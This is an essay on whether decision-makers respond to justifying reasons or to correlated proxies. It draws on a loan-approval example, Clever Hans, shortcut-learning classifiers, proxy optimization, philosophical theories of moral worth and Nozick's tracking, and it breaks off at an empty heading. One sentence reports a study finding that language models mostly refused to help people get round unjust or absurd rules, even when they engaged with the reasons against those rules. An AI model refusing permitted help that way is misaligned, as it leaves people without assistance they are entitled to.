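# Whether a decision-maker responds to the reasons that justify its decisions or only to correlated signs, and how to tell

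## The question and the terms it needs

A decision-maker can reach the right verdicts by responding to what makes them right or by responding to something that usually accompanies it. As long as the two occur together, both kinds of decision-maker reach the same verdicts, so a record of correct decisions cannot show which kind produced it. Philosophers face this problem when they ask whether a person who did the right thing deserves credit for it, which they call the question of moral worth. Engineers face it when a system that learned from examples scores well and nobody knows what it learned.

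Suppose a bank trains a system to approve small loans for applicants who can repay and refuse the rest. It trains the system on 1,000 past applications, half from people who could repay and half from people who could not. Of the 500 who could repay, 480 wrote tidy applications, as did 20 of the 500 who could not. A system that approved every tidy application and refused every untidy one would therefore decide 960 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Suppose a second system works out from payslips and debts whether an applicant can afford the instalments, but misjudges 40 of the 1,000 applicants because some payslips are out of date. Both systems would score 96 per cent.

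In this example, the ability to repay is the *justifying factor*, the feature of a case that makes a decision correct by the intended standard. The *intended criterion* is the rule the bank wants the system to use to get from such factors to decisions ("approve those who can repay"). Both terms are relative to somebody's standard. A charity that lends to people in hardship has a different criterion, under which need is a justifying factor. Using these terms does not imply that either standard is better.

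Tidiness is a *proxy*, meaning a feature that correlates with a justifying factor over some range of cases but does not itself justify the decision. The correlation is strong in the bank's file, which is the only data the system has had, but it may not hold in other cases.

*Sensitivity* and *tracking* are two ways a decision can depend on a feature. A decision is sensitive to a feature if it varies with that feature, whatever the cause. Even the tidiness system is sensitive to the ability to repay, since it approves 96 per cent of the people who can repay and 4 per cent of those who cannot. Tracking is a stronger condition, which requires the decision to follow the justifying factor, as far as the available evidence shows it, even when a proxy indicates a different decision. Only 40 applications in the file test for tracking, those of the 20 untidy people who could repay and the 20 tidy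 people who could not. A case like these, in which the factor and the proxy support different decisions, is a *dissociating case*. The definition of tracking refers to the available evidence because a system that tracks the ability to repay may still approve an applicant with well-forged payslips, and that mistake should not count against its tracking.

*Awareness*, as a technical term, means representing a factor as bearing on the decision. The term is functional and doesn't imply consciousness. Having the information is not enough for awareness. A lending system might store an applicant's correct income to fill in a tax field without ever connecting it to whether the loan should be approved.

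### Two kinds of proxy

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* is a philosophical paper on what happens when people maximise a simplified measure of something they value. It classifies proxies by how they relate to what they stand in for. A *subset proxy* measures some of the relevant features and leaves out the others, as a step count does with health. A *correlated proxy* measures something else that is correlated with the feature of interest.

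A lender that looks only at income relies on a subset proxy. Income is part of what makes a person able to repay, but debts matter too, so the lender will approve high earners who owe too much to repay the loan. Tidiness is a correlated proxy because it is not part of what makes a person able to repay. Adding debts to income brings the lender closer to the intended criterion, but adding spelling and straight margins to tidiness only makes it better at judging neatness. Neth also mentions measures that include all the right features but weigh them wrongly. A lender that counted a euro of savings the same as a euro of monthly income would be an example.

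### Four possibilities

A system can act on a factor without being aware of it, or be aware of it without acting on it, so there are four cases to distinguish. In the table, tidiness stands for whatever proxy the system uses.

| Arrangement | What moves the decision | Represents ability to repay as a reason | Verdict on an untidy applicant who can repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the factor and acts on it | Ability to repay | Yes | Approve |
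| Represents the factor but does not act on it | Tidiness | Yes | Refuse |
| Acts on the factor without representing it as a justification | Ability to repay | No | Approve |
| Responds only to a proxy | Tidiness | No | Refuse |

A decision can follow a factor without any awareness of it as a reason. A printed scorecard, for example, subtracts debts from income and compares the remainder with the instalment, but represents nothing as a reason. Awareness can also fail to guide action, as when a loan officer knows that an applicant can be trusted to repay but refuses the loan because the form is messy. Similarly, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that language models engaged with the reason against an unjust or absurd rule in 57.5 per cent of cases but still mostly refused to help anyone get round it.

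The verdicts in the last column only separate systems that act on the factor from systems that do not. A scorecard gets the same verdict as a system that understands why an applicant should have a loan, because both lend to an untidy applicant who can repay.

### The horse and the watermark

The older of the two standard cases dates from Berlin in 1904. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, reports how he and his colleagues examined a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, even for strangers when his owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, was away. A commission of thirteen had already investigated that September whether anybody was helping the horse by deliberate tricks, and found nobody who was. Retellings often say, wrongly, that it vouched for the horse's arithmetic.

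Pfungst gave Hans the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials when he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the totals, Hans got 29 of 31.

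Tests with blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. Wearing a large pair, he answered correctly in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. He was responding to movements of the questioner's head. He started tapping when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly as the count reached the expected number. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but stayed bent forward until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen.

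The questioner's head movements were a very reliable proxy for the right answer because the questioner had done the sum. Asking Hans more sums in the ordinary way would therefore never have revealed that he was relying on those movements. Even a test designed to reveal this could fail. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, it was unclear in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see the questioner, and he answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it appear that the horse did not need visual signs.

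The other case comes from machine learning. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier, where 100 would mean ranking every horse picture above every picture without a horse. The researchers then traced each classification back to the pixels that had contributed to it. The network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark that had gone unnoticed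 for almost a decade. When the researchers cut the watermark out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse there.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this classifier with Hans to argue that a correct output does not show how the system reached it. That is right, but the paper overstates the watermark's role when it says the classifier identified horses "almost perfectly" by it. The classifier scored 80, and a mark on one horse picture in five could hardly have produced that score alone. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the classifier's verdicts by what had driven them, they found several strategies: the watermark in upright pictures, the watermark in wide ones, wooden hurdles and other show-ground scenery, and, in some pictures,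 a horse with its rider. A single system can therefore belong in different rows of the table for different pictures. The neural network also relied on a correlated sign in some cases. It recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that the researchers' software had added to make the pictures square.

The problem persists in newer models. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that very large models trained on varied data still pick up irrelevant features, and concludes that scale alone does not fix this. *Model Science* (2025) reports the same problem in models that learn without labels, some of which group images by the text logos in them, a cue similar to the horse watermark.

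Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech recordings, using either the full audio or only the stretches without speech. In a collection of speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of muscle control that impairs speech, one set of acoustic features scored 0.90 (out of 1) on the silences and 0.82 on the full recordings. That collection has only fifteen speakers, and the pattern varies across collections. In one of the Parkinson's collections, a different feature set scored 0.87 on full audio and 0.52 on silence. The experiment shows that a proxy is available, but a classifier given the full recording may or may not use it.

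### Why a high score is not enough

The usual safeguard is to test a system on cases it has not seen. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test cases often share the accidental correlations of the training cases, so a high test score overstates how well the system will do elsewhere. If the bank sets aside 200 of its 1,000 applications at random for testing, tidiness will work about as well on those as on the rest.

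The two lending systems' results diverge when circumstances change. Suppose the bank moves to an online form that sets every application in the same neat type. Next year's 1,000 applications all look tidy, so the tidiness system approves every one of them. If half the applicants can repay, it is right half the time, even though nobody has tried to deceive the bank. The system that reads payslips is still right 96 per cent of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected a similar failure from their watermark reader, which they thought would probably miss horses outside the benchmark.

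They also differ when someone tries to manipulate the decision. Once people learn that neatness wins loans, brokers will tidy up applications for a fee, and the people with most reason to pay are those the bank would otherwise refuse. Among the brokers' customers, a tidy application may even suggest a worse borrower. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

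Neth gives a reason to expect this, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The model describes the state of the world by several features, only some of which the proxy measures. Increasing any feature uses resources, and the total is limited. If a process keeps raising the proxy until it settles at the maximum, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources still used for that feature could have gone into one that the proxy measures. In Neth's example, the true value of a state is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, the constraint is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. At *x* = *y* = 3, the true value is 6. Maximising the proxy from there leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, which lowers the true value to about 4.25.

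The harm depends on the starting state. Starting from *x* = *y* = 2, with a true value of 4, the same end point is a small improvement. Neth's condition for a loss is that the starting state contains some of a neglected feature, and that any attainable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the starting state. The result applies only to the long run and does not specify how soon the loss occurs.

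A loan applicant with a hundred euros to spend on improving his chances can put the money towards a debt or a broker. If the bank's system responds to how tidy an application is, the broker is the better use of the money. People will also try to satisfy a system that tracks the ability to repay. Some will forge their payslips, but others will pay down what they owe before they apply, and those applicants really can repay.

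## Doing the right thing for the right reason

A loan applicant who pays off a debt only to please the bank has done the right thing by paying what he owed, but that does not settle whether he deserves moral credit for it. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) distinguishes an action's moral desirability, which is how right or wrong it is, from its moral worth, which is how much praise or blame the person deserves for doing it. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to, the gifts are equally desirable but the donors do not deserve equal praise. Philosophers can accept this distinction whatever they think makes actions right. John Stuart Mill, for example, was a utilitarian who thought that a motive makes no difference to the morality of an act but a great difference to what we should think of the person.

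### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

Roughly, the compassionate donor gave for the right reason and the other donor did not. But "reason" has several uses that are easily confused. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and the normative reasons that make an action right are its justifying factors. A *motivating reason* is a consideration someone acts for, whether or not it is a good one. An *explanatory reason* is anything that helps explain why someone acted, including things she did not act for and may not know about.

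The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has an example that distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Galahad hates Paraguayans and wants to destroy them. A well-intentioned acquaintance, hoping to make his hatred harmless, has persuaded him that the most efficient method is to stick pins in a Paraguayan flag, and he is now doing so. No normative reason supports what he is doing, but he has a motivating reason, because he believes it will help destroy Paraguayans. The acquaintance's trick explains why he is doing it, so it is an explanatory reason. It is not the reason he acts on, because he does not know he was tricked.

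An agent's motivating reasons explain their action, but an action can also have explanations that aren't the agent's reasons, as the teaching notes for MIT's *24.231 Ethics* point out. Much of the argument about moral worth depends on whether people are always aware of the reasons that motivate them, a question the notes also raise.

### The shopkeeper

Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepts that he does the right thing. But his motive is profit, which is not what makes fair prices right, so he earns no moral credit. Kant says that when an action merely conforms to the moral law, the conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", because a motive that is not moral will sometimes produce right actions but will often produce wrong ones. Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, counts this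 passage among the best known in moral philosophy.

Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper's fairness would be accidental even if it were reliable. He is fair to customers who might talk, but he might well cheat a traveller who will never come back. If an invisible hand ensured that the profit motive always led to right actions, he would never cheat anyone, yet it would still seem an accident that he acts well. Arpaly compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the love of scandal. The book is very good, but what attracts this reader to it is irrelevant to its literary merit. Likewise, what attracts the shopkeeper to fair prices is irrelevant to why they are right.

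In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* (2020), Singh agrees that even extreme reliability would not earn the shopkeeper credit, but rejects much of the rest of Arpaly's theory.

If they are right, even a perfectly reliable proxy is not the reason that justifies a decision. In the invisible-hand world, the most profitable price is always the fair one, so no case can separate the two. The shopkeeper's ledger is identical to that of a trader who cares about not cheating people. But the shopkeeper is responding to profit and the trader to fairness, and profit does not justify a price even if it always accompanies a fair one.

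The argument rests on an intuition about a very strange world, and people may carry their ordinary distrust of profit-seekers into it. "Accident" is also an odd word for something that could not have turned out otherwise, but the judgement about credit does not depend on the word. A customer who learned that the shopkeeper did not care at all whether he cheated her would see nothing to admire in his fairness, however safe she was. The argument shows that reliability is not enough for credit, but it leaves open whether some reliability is also necessary, which is the point Kantians raise against Arpaly.

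### The Coincident Reasons Thesis

Markovits (2010) generalizes the diagnosis of the shopkeeper in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Her Coincident Reasons Thesis is that an action is morally worthy if and only if the reasons that motivate the agent to do it are the reasons that morally justify it. Arpaly holds much the same view, which philosophers call the *right-making features view*.

The person must also care about the justifying reason for its own sake. Someone who pulls a man out of a fire because the man needs help, but who cares about that need only as a chance to become a hero, is in the same position as the shopkeeper. A good motive is not enough either. *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham, 2021) describes Leo, who goes to a charity gala because he justifiably believes it will raise money to fight homelessness, but the organisers intend to embezzle the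 money. Going is right because Leo promised to meet a colleague there, but he has forgotten the promise and keeps it only by accident.

Markovits judges the moral worth of an act only by the reasons that actually moved the agent. Suppose a woman who loves her dog risks her life to save a group of strangers, though she would have saved the dog instead if it had been in danger too. Markovits thinks that what she would have done for the dog does not reduce the moral worth of saving the strangers.

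Arpaly adds that an action has more moral worth the stronger the concern behind it. One of her philanthropists would go on helping people even if she were severely depressed. Another helps as long as nothing serious is troubling her. A third gives to charity on a Sunday morning, but would not have done so if the telephone hadn't rung or her credit card hadn't been near the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but they care to different degrees and so deserve different amounts of praise.

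Markovits measures an action's degree of moral worth by how far the reasons motivating it coincide with the normative reasons that justify it. One objection is that a motivating reason has only one kind of strength, how hard it pushes someone to act, while a normative reason has two. Its *requiring strength* is its power to make it wrong not to act, and its *justifying strength* is its power to make an action permissible despite the reasons against it. When these differ, the strength of a motivating reason cannot match both. For example, a stranger's need for a kidney has a great deal of justifying strength, because it makes it reasonable for a donor to risk her own health, but much less requiring strength, because nobody is obliged to donate.

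The problem remains if motivation has to match only how strongly a reason requires an act. The stranger's need moves the donor much more strongly than it requires her to give, so her motivation is a poor match, and she has less moral worth than someone who does the bare minimum. The only way to avoid that result is to deny that anyone ever does more than duty requires. This seems a serious objection to measuring moral worth by matching strengths. It does not affect the claim that the motivating and justifying reasons must be the same considerations, or Arpaly's measure, which depends on how much the donor cares.

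Markovits argues that the thesis has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts this against utilitarianism. A conflict could arise because, if maximising happiness is the only thing that makes a rescue right, someone who dives into a river simply because a child is drowning has not acted for the reason that justifies the dive.

### Huckleberry Finn

The hardest test of the thesis is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing while convinced that it is wrong. Huck travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He searches for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in because it is "the right thing". But when he gets the chance, he cannot go through with it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well remain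 a bad boy. Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*, doing the right thing against one's own best judgement.

Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from turning Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought he was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if he had helped Jim because of a primitive mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. The mechanism would explain his action, but he would not have acted for a reason.

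She finds another reading more interesting. While they travel together, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person like himself, although he never reflects on them. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black people as less than human. If this is why he cannot turn Jim in, he is responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping him right. The reason that motivates him then also justifies his action, so he deserves credit under the Coincident Reasons Thesis. His case is the one, of the four distinguished earlier, in which someone acts on a factor without representing it as a justification.

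Huck's refusal to turn Jim in on the raft could be a response to the reasons that make it right, or it could be mere squeamishness. His behavior in other situations would help show which. If he were only squeamish, he would be just as reluctant to hand over a murderer in chains, and he might not mind signing a paper that sent Jim back to slavery out of his sight.

Arpaly also compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels to show why strength of concern matters. Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, complained of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he considered weakness of will. If he had been too tired to resist one evening and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have acted against his own judgement and, we can assume, for the same reasons as Huck. But Huck's concern was strong enough to make him help Jim without fatigue, while Goebbels usually overcame his compassion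 with ease. His act would owe more to fatigue than to concern, so it would earn him hardly any praise.

The opposite failure, knowing the reasons for an act but not acting on them, is more familiar. Arpaly's Mary knows that failing to return a friend's book promptly will break a promise and cause distress. She feels guilty but keeps it, because it is freezing outside and she does not care enough to walk to the post office.

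Arpaly still values moral understanding. She grants that Huck would be a better person if his convictions were not appalling. People who cannot tell their virtues from their vices are likely to try to make themselves worse, and some right actions, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for someone who deliberates badly. She claims only that Huck can earn credit for helping Jim without knowing that he ought to.

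### Acting because it is right

Many Kantians reject that claim. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), argues that a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of concern for doing what is right and knowledge that it is right. This is a version of the *rightness view*, on which the rightness of the action must motivate the agent. On this view, Huck's action has no moral worth if Arpaly describes his mind correctly. Zoë Johnson King's weaker version, as described in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023), requires the agent to do the right thing deliberately but not to know that it is right.

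Kantians begin their case by pointing out how easily good feelings can lead people to act wrongly. In an example that Isserow adapts from Barbara Herman, someone who likes to be helpful sees an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and rightly lends a hand. The same wish to help would have led them to help an art thief. In Sliwa's example, Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save him from great embarrassment. Suppose she could have saved him from it only by killing his ex-boyfriend. Sliwa argues that if nothing in Jean's motive rules out the killing, she did the right thing only by luck.

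Isserow thinks this is unfair to helpful people. She would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but that does not mean she would help the friend set off a nuclear bomb. The Kantian can still make a weaker complaint, that a desire to help does not guarantee that someone will act rightly.

A desire to do what is right does not guarantee this either. The philosopher Thomas Hurka points out that someone who wants to do her duty may still assist the thief if she falsely believes that duties to help override duties to respect property. Even when such a person acts rightly, she may do so by luck. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He very much wants to kill Tamara, but he holds back because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He is right that he should not kill her, and he acts on that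 belief, but her being Jewish is not why killing her would be wrong.

This is why Sliwa requires knowledge as well as concern. Ron's belief that he should spare Tamara is true, but it rests on a false principle, so it is hard to call knowledge. Someone who knows that an action is right cannot be mistaken about it, and Sliwa thinks this gives motive a stable link to right action that a mere wish to do right lacks.

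Cases of moral advice also support the knowledge requirement. Suppose someone who does not know what to do asks a wise friend and follows the answer without learning the reasons behind it. She seems to deserve praise, but she can hardly have acted for the features that make the action right if she does not know what they are. *Praise without Perfection* presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the right-making features view. Depending on how they define those features, they must either deny her credit or give moral worth to wrong actions by unsavoury characters. The knowledge requirement avoids the problem because good advice can give her knowledge that the action is right.

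Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, uses an example about advice to argue the opposite, that an action can have full moral worth without moral knowledge. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck and so falls short of knowledge. In Sinhababu's example, two people text a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer, and the other happens to get the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone. Only the first person gains moral knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks their actions have equal moral worth. The second person did the right thing by luck, as a defender of the knowledge requirement could point out, but the luck was in who held the phone. Both people received the same message, had the same grounds for trusting it and responded to it in the same way, so it is difficult to see why one deserves less credit.

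Johnson King objects that requiring knowledge is also too demanding when success is uncertain. A swimmer who attempts a rescue with little chance of success does not know that she is saving anyone, but her action can have moral worth if she succeeds.

Others object to being motivated by rightness itself. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right is "a fetish or moral vice". This objection applies to people who care about nothing except rightness. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that a concern for being moral need not be an obsession, and someone can care about a friend and also about treating the friend rightly.

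Singh points out that the argument for requiring knowledge does not support the rightness view in particular. Someone who thinks the agent should be motivated by right-making features could also require her to know that those features make the action right. She would then recognize that the features justify the action without being motivated by rightness itself.

### What makes a right action non-accidental

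Both sides claim that the motive they favour makes it no accident that the agent does right. According to Isserow, they usually take this to mean that the motive would also have led her to act rightly in other circumstances, yet they also hold that only the motives she actually had are relevant to her credit. Sliwa, for example, dismisses what Jean would have done in other circumstances as irrelevant. Isserow doubts that anyone can satisfy both demands. She proposes a weaker condition, that the agent act competently from morally relevant concerns, which people on either side could accept. Fearnley instead strengthens the right-reasons thesis by adding a condition about what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

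Singh thinks that even a perfect match between motivating and justifying reasons can be a coincidence. Jack, a surgeon, sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts the wound to drain the venom, because draining venom fascinates him. A defender of Arpaly and Markovits can answer that draining venom has no moral importance in itself, so Singh changes the case. Now Jack acts because the cut will save the stranger's life, but saving lives interests him in the same way that draining venom did, and he sees no moral significance in it. Singh denies him credit in both versions. Many people will feel differently about the second, which Singh explains by saying that an interest in venom is creepier. That explanation will not persuade someone who thinks that caring about a stranger's life for its own sake is what deserves praise.

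Another of Singh's cases is harder to dismiss. Anna must either tell a friend a painful truth or lie to spare her feelings. She cares deeply about truth and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without hesitating. On balance, this happens to be right. Like the lender who looks only at income, Anna attends to one relevant feature and ignores another. She would have told the truth even if it had been trivial and the pain terrible.

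Singh concludes that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it for moral reasons that are sufficient to make it right, and these reasons move her because she takes them to be sufficient. Her concern for rightness guides which considerations move her but is not itself one of them. Singh can still give Huck Finn credit for helping Jim by supposing that Huck tacitly treats Jim's personhood as a moral reason, whatever he says.

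The case of Anna seems to require only part of this. It shows that she must respond to her friend's pain as well as to the truth, and give each its proper weight. It leaves open whether she must also think of them as moral considerations. Singh finds it hard to see how anyone could weigh them without some concern for doing right, but Arpaly denies that moral deliberation needs such a concern.

Tal and Tierney argue that caring about what makes an action right and caring about its rightness can each affect its moral worth. They start with wrong actions, because they think intuitions about blame may be more reliable than intuitions about praise, and argue that both kinds of motive affect how much blame a person deserves. They expect praise to work in the same way, so they extend the conclusion to right actions.

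For an agent to deserve credit for doing the right thing, Cunningham requires more than acting for the reason that makes it right, but less than believing that it is right. Suppose Lucy promised her partner that she would do the school run, and she does it because she promised. If she reasoned it through, though, she would say that even unimportant work meetings generally outweigh promises to family, and that she may ignore this today only because keeping the promise will also make her happy. Her decision reflects this confusion, so it seems an accident that she gets it right, even though she acts for the reason that makes the school run right. On Cunningham's account, Lucy lacks know-how. An agent deserves credit when she responds to the features that make her action right by using her know-how for responding to features of that kind, which she can have even if she would deny that the action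 is right.

Cunningham argues that knowing how to respond to a reason is an ability that an action can manifest only by being a correct response to that reason. This is a reply to the objection that such know-how is just a disposition to get things right most of the time. If it were, credit would again depend on reliability, which the shopkeeper's case was supposed to rule out.

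## Following a factor through its signs

Cunningham gives credit for responding to the reason that makes an act right, so the account needs a way to tell a response from a coincidence. The obvious way is to compare cases. If two applicants have equally tidy forms but only one can repay, a system that tracks the ability to repay should approve that one and refuse the other. If both can repay but only one has a tidy form, it should approve both. On this simple definition, a system tracks a factor if its decision changes with the factor when the proxy stays the same, and does not change with the proxy when the factor stays the same.

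Let *d*(*r*, *t*) be the decision, where *r* is 1 if the applicant can repay and 0 if not, and *t* is 1 if the application is tidy and 0 if not. Tracking requires that *d*(1, *t*) ≠ *d*(0, *t*) for both values of *t*, and that *d*(*r*, 1) = *d*(*r*, 0) for both values of *r*. The tidiness system meets neither condition.

### Nozick's test for knowledge

Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for knowledge in 1981, developing an idea that Becker and Black trace to earlier work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) sets out his conditions: a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true. The third condition excludes beliefs that are true by accident, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.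 When a belief is accidentally true, there is a situation much like the actual one in which it is false and the person still holds it. Philosophers call the third condition "sensitivity", but it is stricter than sensitivity as defined earlier, which requires only that a decision vary with a feature.

Suppose the tidiness system approves a tidy applicant who can repay. If she had lost her job last year, she would probably have written just as tidily, and the system would have approved her anyway. The system that reads payslips would have refused her. Nozick's condition separates these two systems, but it does not always expose reliance on a proxy, because it lets the proxy change along with the factor. If the answer to a sum had been eight instead of seven, the questioner would have expected eight and Clever Hans would have tapped eight times. To show that the sum itself made no difference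 to the horse, we have to change the sum while holding the questioner's movements fixed, as the simple definition requires.

### Why the simple definition fails

Nobody can observe the ability to repay directly, because it depends partly on what will happen over the next few years. A lender learns about it through documents such as payslips and bank statements. A payslip is a sign of income but does not make anyone able to repay, so by the definition given earlier it is a proxy too.

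If "the proxy" covers every sign the lender has, holding it fixed means giving the lender the same file whether or not the applicant can repay, and no lender could decide those two cases differently. An honest tracker also fails the other half of the definition, because a well-forged payslip can change its decision even when the applicant's ability to repay stays the same.

Nozick's theory has the same difficulty. In one example, a grandmother sees her grandson running about and knows that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Nozick therefore asks only what she would believe if he were ill and she used the same method, which is looking at him. But Barrington points out that Nozick offers no principled way to say what counts as the same method. If the method is watching the boy dash around energetically,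 he must still be dashing around in the imagined case where he is ill, and she will think he is well. The same problem arises for every belief if the method includes all the evidence, so no belief would pass Nozick's test.

One could hold only the suspicious proxy fixed and let the other signs vary. This works for Hans, but it is too harsh on a lender that has only an application form. If tidy applicants do repay more often, the lender has good reason to count tidiness, and counting it is a way of following the ability to repay.

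We must also decide which alternative to imagine. Barrington describes someone who sees lightning and expects thunder. If no thunder were coming, either there was no lightning, in which case she would not expect thunder, or the lightning made no sound, in which case she still would. The first alternative is usually the natural one, but Barrington constructs a case in which it is not. An official authorises a nuclear strike that wipes out a country, and he concludes that his friend Frank, who was there, is dead. Unknown to anyone, a person could survive this bomb by standing on his head in tin foil with a mouthful of tomato juice while humming the birthday song. The smallest change to the world that would have saved Frank is that he was doing this, and the official would still have believed he was dead. Nozick's condition therefore implies that the official does not know that Frank is dead,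 which Barrington finds implausible.

The same can happen with loans. Suppose an applicant has fifteen years of good payslips. The smallest change that would make her unable to repay might be her employer going bankrupt this morning, before any document shows it. A careful lender would still approve her, but this would not show that the lender ignores whether people can repay.

### Evidence and substitutes

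Trackers and non-trackers can both rely on proxies, but trackers use them as *evidence* and non-trackers use them as *substitutes*. A proxy serves as evidence if it affects the decision only by changing how likely the decision-maker thinks the factor is. It serves as a substitute if it settles the decision regardless of other evidence about the factor.

The difference appears when more information arrives. Imagine another bank where half of all applicants can repay. Tidy applications come from 90 per cent of those who can repay and 10 per cent of those who cannot. The bank wants to lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.8. Before the tracker looks at an application, the odds of repayment are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many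 times more likely the evidence is if the applicant can repay than if not. For a tidy application the ratio is 9 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and the tracker would approve.

Now the applicant's bank records show a string of missed payments. Suppose such records are 99 times as common among people who cannot repay as among people who can, and are independent of tidiness within each group. The odds that the applicant can repay become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 0.08. The tracker reverses its decision, but a lender that uses tidiness as a substitute for ability to repay still approves the loan.

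Suppose instead that no bank records arrive, but the bank tells both lenders that a clerk retyped every application. Tidiness is then uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1, so the tracker's estimated probability of repayment returns to 0.5. The substitute-user still approves the application. The table also includes an untidy applicant whose bank records favour repayment 99 to 1.

| Information about the applicant | Odds of repayment | Probability | Tracker | Substitute-user |
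|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy application | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| Tidy application, bad bank records | 1 to 11 | 0.08 | Refuse | Approve |
| Tidy application, retyped by a clerk | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Refuse | Approve |
| Untidy application, good bank records | 11 to 1 | 0.92 | Approve | Refuse |

This suggests revising the simple definition to hold fixed how strongly the evidence supports the factor, rather than the factor itself. Two files that make repayment equally probable should then get the same decision, whatever signs they contain. The simple definition remains correct when the lender knows for certain whether the applicant can repay, since tidiness then provides no further evidence. Under the revised definition, a tracker still counts as one when forged or mistaken documents mislead it.

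A system can use a proxy as evidence without calculating probabilities. A printed scorecard could add points for tidiness and subtract them for missed payments. With the right number of points, it would make the same decisions as the tracker in every row except the one with the clerk. There it would approve, because it has no box for the news that tidiness no longer indicates repayment. Other evidence can outweigh the points for tidiness, but nothing on the scorecard can remove them. Whether this stops the scorecard from tracking depends on whether the news counts as evidence available to it. Either way, the bank cannot rely on the scorecard once the link between tidiness and repayment changes.

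A lender that uses tidiness as evidence can also look like a substitute-user, if it sincerely but wrongly believes that tidiness favours repayment 999 to 1. With the bad bank records, its odds would be 999 to 99, or about 10 to 1, and it would approve the loan. The difference shows when it learns about the clerk, because its odds then fall to 1 to 99 and it refuses.

One of Barrington's medical examples shows that a person can satisfy Nozick's conditions while ignoring evidence of this kind. A doctor tells a patient that overwhelming evidence has discredited an old test for a disease, and offers her a reliable one. She chooses the old test anyway, gets a positive result and believes she has the disease. The old test is in fact extremely accurate, and the evidence against it is a huge coincidence. If she did not have the disease, the test would have been negative and she would not believe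 she had it. Barrington thinks she still does not know that she is ill. In the terms used here, the test result is a substitute for her, because she relies on it despite having strong reason to think it uninformative. She is lucky that the test is reliable, but this does not improve her use of the result. That fits Arpaly's view that even a perfectly reliable profit motive would earn the shopkeeper no credit.

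### The frog and the fly

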